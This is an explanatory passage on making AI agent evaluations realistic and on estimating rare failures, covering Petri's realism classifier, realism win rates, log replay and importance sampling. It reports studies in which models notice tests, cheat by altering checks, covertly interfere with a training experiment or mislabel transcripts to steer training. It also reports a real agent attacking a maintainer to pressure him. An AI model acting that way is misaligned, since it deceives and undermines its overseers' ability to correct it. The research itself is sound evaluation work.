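Version B differs from the driving version because an agent can usually stop, for example by refusing to pay until a person confirms the account. It can therefore get through nearly every scenario safely, and a reference agent that refused every task would have a solution rate of 100%. The requirement is meaningful only if the agent must also complete legitimate work.

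Many contradictions come from how evaluators build the agent's tools. An easy method is to have a language model imitate them. When the agent requests an account balance, for example, the model writes a plausible reply. Evaluators can invent almost any tool this way, but no database stores the balance, so the imitating model has to keep each reply consistent with its earlier ones. In three of 80 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro with improvised environments, the tested model noticed something wrong with the data and wrote that it was in a test or a mock environment. It never did so in 80 audits that followed a detailed plan of the files and tools, though three cases are too few to establish a difference. The plans did make repeated runs comparable, whereas the improvised environments changed each time.

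The alternative is to run real software. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lets agents use the actual programming interfaces of services such as Slack and Google Calendar in an isolated environment, and checks whether the stored data changed as it should. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a compromise for customer-service agents: tools that would change something return invented replies in the correct format, while searches can still use the company's real knowledge base. A batch of 100 test conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls. But the method doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects. In the invoice example, it could show whether the agent orders a payment, but not what happens if the payment goes through twice.

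### Petri's realism classifier

A model may also notice that a scenario is artificial, recognise that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. According to OpenAI, this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of tests that judge alignment by behaviour. There is no comparable reason to expect a crash-prone driving program to drive better in a simulator.

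In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the *auditor*, tests another. The auditor starts from a short scenario description, plays the user and writes the tools' replies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a *realism classifier*, another language model that checks the auditor's work at every turn.

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool reply.
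2. The classifier judges whether a real deployment could believably contain it.
3. If the draft is too implausible, the classifier requests a rewrite before anything reaches the tested model.
4. The tested model responds to the accepted version, and the auditor drafts its next move.

The classifier must not remove everything unusual, because a test may need some unusual cues to provoke the behaviour it studies. These are *task* cues, such as access to secrets or conflicting goals. *Environment* cues include inconsistent tool replies, implausible users and obviously planted temptations. In the invoice example, the request to pay a new account is a task cue and the contradictory bank balance is an environment cue. Anthropic wanted to remove only environment cues, but acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

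Anthropic also rewrote the scenario descriptions by hand, adding concrete background so that the auditor had less to invent. It measured how often the tested models said they might be in a test. For Claude models, the median reduction in such statements was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone and 47.3% with both. Independent effects would give a combined reduction of roughly 51%, so the two methods seem to overlap little. The figures don't cover cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

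After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because some models missed or ignored the planted opportunities, which now appeared later and among mundane material. Suppose a model misuses an opportunity in 20% of the runs in which it notices one. If it notices an obvious opportunity every time but a subtle one only half the time, making the opportunity subtle lowers the measured rate from 20% to 10%, although the model is no safer.

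Driving generators such as SaFeR also trade danger against realism, but they do so by making the attacker milder. In Petri, the opportunity for harm remains, but the agent may never encounter it. Whether the lower rate is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the agent would overlook the same file in real use, 10% is the better estimate of how often it causes harm. To learn what the agent does when it sees the opportunity, the evaluator should count only the runs in which it opened the file.

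### The realism win rate

Asking a model whether a single transcript looks real gives unreliable answers. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests. They used a comparison instead. A judge model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to say which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is

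(pairs in which the judge picks the test) / (all pairs)

A judge that cannot tell them apart should pick the test about half the time.

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real deployment materials to copy or adapt, including system prompts (an assistant's standing instructions), tool definitions and program code. In each of their five scenarios, a user asks for a bug fix and forbids any change to the automated checks, but one check is impossible to pass. This could happen in real use, because real checks contain mistakes. The tested model can report the problem, but some models cheat by altering the check.

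With the real materials, the average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge objected less often that a test was "too clean". It mentioned inconsistent tool replies slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of. Sonnet 4.5, the tested model, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

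Real materials help less when the task itself is suspicious. In another scenario, a model learns that a newer version will replace it and that it can prevent the shutdown. With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Realistic user messages did not make whole conversations realistic. In tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a generator based on real user messages raised the win rate of opening messages from 23% to 47% but did not improve the win rate of full transcripts. The judge noticed unrealistic user behaviour less often, but still objected to the harmful subject and to conversations that developed too neatly. Checking messages individually would miss that last fault.

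Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the task from the environment more cleanly. They collected records of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They then summarised the tasks and used an improved version of Petri to simulate them, so the real and simulated sessions contained the same kinds of task. When three Claude models had to identify which session came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

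The models still recognised that scenarios giving them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research were tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues argue that if agents did such work in real use, they would be equally suspicious there, so the test would still represent their behaviour. This argument requires the tasks to be equally common in both settings. If real agents seldom receive such tasks, a model can treat the task itself as evidence of a test.

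### More computing, and a fragile measure

Evaluators can also use more computing power to make tests more realistic. In one method, the auditor drafts an action, the tested model criticises its realism, and the auditor rewrites it. The tested model then chooses between the new draft and the best one so far. Several of these contests can run in parallel, with a final round between the winners. The method roughly tripled the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and about halved how often the tested models mentioned a test. Each further gain in the win rate required a multiple of the previous computing power, and the rate stayed below 50%.

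More realistic audits found slightly more worrying behaviour in the two Claude models and slightly less in GPT-5.5, so realism doesn't always expose more faults. When the same computing power was used for longer audits with several attempts, the worst attempt showed more worrying behaviour than anything the realism method found, but the audits were less convincing. Evaluators of driving systems face the same choice between searching for danger and staying close to real use. Relying on the tested model's criticism is also risky, because the model could give misleading advice that keeps future tests recognisable.

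The win rate also depends on the order of the transcripts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, tests won 30 to 43 percentage points more often if they came second in the pair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of pairs and identifies the test correctly in the rest. The order then shifts the win rate by 40 points, and the average over both orders is 20%, although the judge recognises the test in every pair it actually compares. A judge that always picked the second transcript would produce a win rate of 50%, which would wrongly suggest that the tests were perfectly realistic.

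The same judges also scored each transcript separately. No test received a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. In direct comparisons, with the order balanced, tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. These figures come from only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but they make any single win rate hard to trust on its own. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is better evidence than the final figure, because Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for both.

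### Convincing is different from possible

Even a reliable win rate would measure only whether a scenario looks real to a model, which can be true of impossible scenarios and false of genuine ones.

| | Looks real to the judge | Looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An ordinary coding session | A real conversation in which the user asks for something harmful |
| Impossible | A contradiction between two records in a long file that the judge overlooks | A payment from an account just reported as empty |

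Kissane and colleagues found that some real conversations look fake. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real conversations with each other, it judged the harmful ones least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so what looks real depends partly on the judge. An evaluator who kept only the scenarios that win these comparisons most often would tend to delete unusual and harmful ones, including rare but possible events.

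A test scenario has to be convincing, because an agent acts on what it believes about its situation. It also has to be possible, because otherwise any failure it produces can't occur in use. A judge model can help assess whether a scenario is convincing, but it has no special means of determining whether the scenario is possible. Running real software can establish that a sequence of tool replies is possible.

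### Where a probability model is missing

Researchers who study driving can fit a model to recordings of traffic. The equivalent for agents would be a probability distribution over the users, tasks, files and tool replies that agents encounter. Outside evaluators would struggle to build one because the logs of real use are mostly private.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI can use its own logs to predict how often a model will misbehave once released. Researchers take past conversations, remove identifying information and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies that contain misbehaviour is the forecast, which OpenAI can check after release. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5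 with GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI also reports that models seem unable to tell these simulated conversations from real ones.

The method resembles log replay and has similar limits. The user's earlier messages respond to an older model, and there is no record of how the user would have answered the new one. Testing only a single reply avoids most of this problem, but an agent may take a hundred actions, and testers have to simulate what its tools return after each. OpenAI's main experiments also leave out business accounts, Codex (its coding agent) and traffic from developers' own programs, where much agent work takes place.

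Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead. OpenAI found that predictions from WildChat were roughly proportional to the real rates, with a correlation of 0.65. The predictions therefore account for about 42% of the variation in those rates, which is enough to help separate common failures from rare ones but not to estimate rates precisely.

Replay also needs too many conversations to measure the rarest failures. If a failure appeared in none of 1.3 million replies, its rate could still be as high as 2.3 per million, at 95% confidence. At a billion replies a day, that would be 2,300 failures.

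### Estimating rare replies

Importance sampling in driving depends on a fitted traffic model, but a language model assigns an exact, known probability to every possible reply to a given prompt. Evaluators with access to the tested model's probabilities can therefore calculate the weights for its replies without fitting a model.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build an unsafe version of the tested model as the generator. They compare the tested model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference as it writes, which makes harmful replies more common. They can also mix the unsafe version's word probabilities with those of the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. After the original takes over, every probability ratio is 1, so the importance weights don't grow very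 large in long replies. The cross-entropy method chooses the settings. Feng and colleagues limited their weights in a similar way, by changing traffic only at critical moments.

The weighted estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Repeated plain sampling also found harmful answers that a single answer per request missed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

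The wording of the request matters even more. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Phi-4, another open model, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to overall risk. Angell and colleagues say that modeling ordinary users would be a valuable next step.

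The judge that labels replies as harmful can also introduce artifacts. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless replies and the true rate of harm were one in 100,000, about 99% of the flagged replies would be false alarms. Souly and colleagues encountered this in their sabotage tests, where every flagged case that people reviewed was harmless.

Poor coverage is a problem here, as it is in driving. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the tested model's parameters to make failures more common, and warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model misses some kinds of failure. The danger is greater when evaluators also search over prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced two importance-sampling methods that search for inputs that make a model produce a chosen word. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating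 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models with one to four layers. In their tests, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the word and so returned zero.

Parulekar and Liu search the model's internal activations and reach the rare event in stages. For example, they split a probability of one in a billion into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The search may reach internal states that no text would produce, so the results depend on how well they have modelled the activations. Their method was less biased than the best alternative in most tests. But the alternative tended to overestimate the probability, and an evaluator might prefer that if they fear missed dangers more than false alarms.

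Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. They first estimate p, the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls along a straight line as that value rises. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores and then extended. In the example below, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

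| Among this many prompts | −log p of the most dangerous | Its probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds. In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It can forecast a known kind of danger at larger scales, but it can't forecast fraudulent invoices if the sample contains none.

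### Are tests for misalignment contrived?

Many tests for *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims that its developers or users don't want, are easy to object to without estimates of how likely their scenarios are in deployment. An evaluator can invent a company, give the agent a reason and an opportunity to disobey, and rewrite the story until some model does. Critics can object that the result reflects the evaluator's persistence more than the agent's own tendencies.

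Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they deliberately searched for striking failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models, and they warn against ranking models by the results. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI project has objected to a training experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion had an effect.

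They reply that a concrete failure gives developers something to measure and prevent before agents receive more authority. They also cite a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, to pressure him into changing his mind after he rejected its code. This case shows that agents can act against people outside a test, but not that any particular invented scenario is likely.

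A controlled comparison is a better answer to the objection, because it keeps the artificial setting constant and changes one detail. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the model was told that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, it was told that they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

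| Judge | Wrong labels, standard | Wrong labels, reversed | Wrong labels, standard with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The stated consequence evidently changed the labels, no matter how artificial the set-up was. Another complaint is that such tests leave the model no acceptable way out, so the last column shows the results when the model had an explicit option to decline. That option removed most of the wrong labels but not all of them, so the forced choice had inflated their rate. The researchers had chosen transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the rates don't describe labelling in general.

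Neither reply gives a risk estimate. As with crash rates, an evaluator would have to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs, but Lynch and colleagues measured only failure rates, in scenarios they chose. Gemini's 11 covert cases in 20 runs of the training-experiment scenario put its failure rate there between 34% and 74%, with 95% confidence. If one agent session in a million resembled that scenario, it would produce about half a failure per million sessions, and if one in a thousand did, about 550. Developers could better estimate how often the scenario occurs by searching their logs for similar situations, including those in which the agent behaved well.
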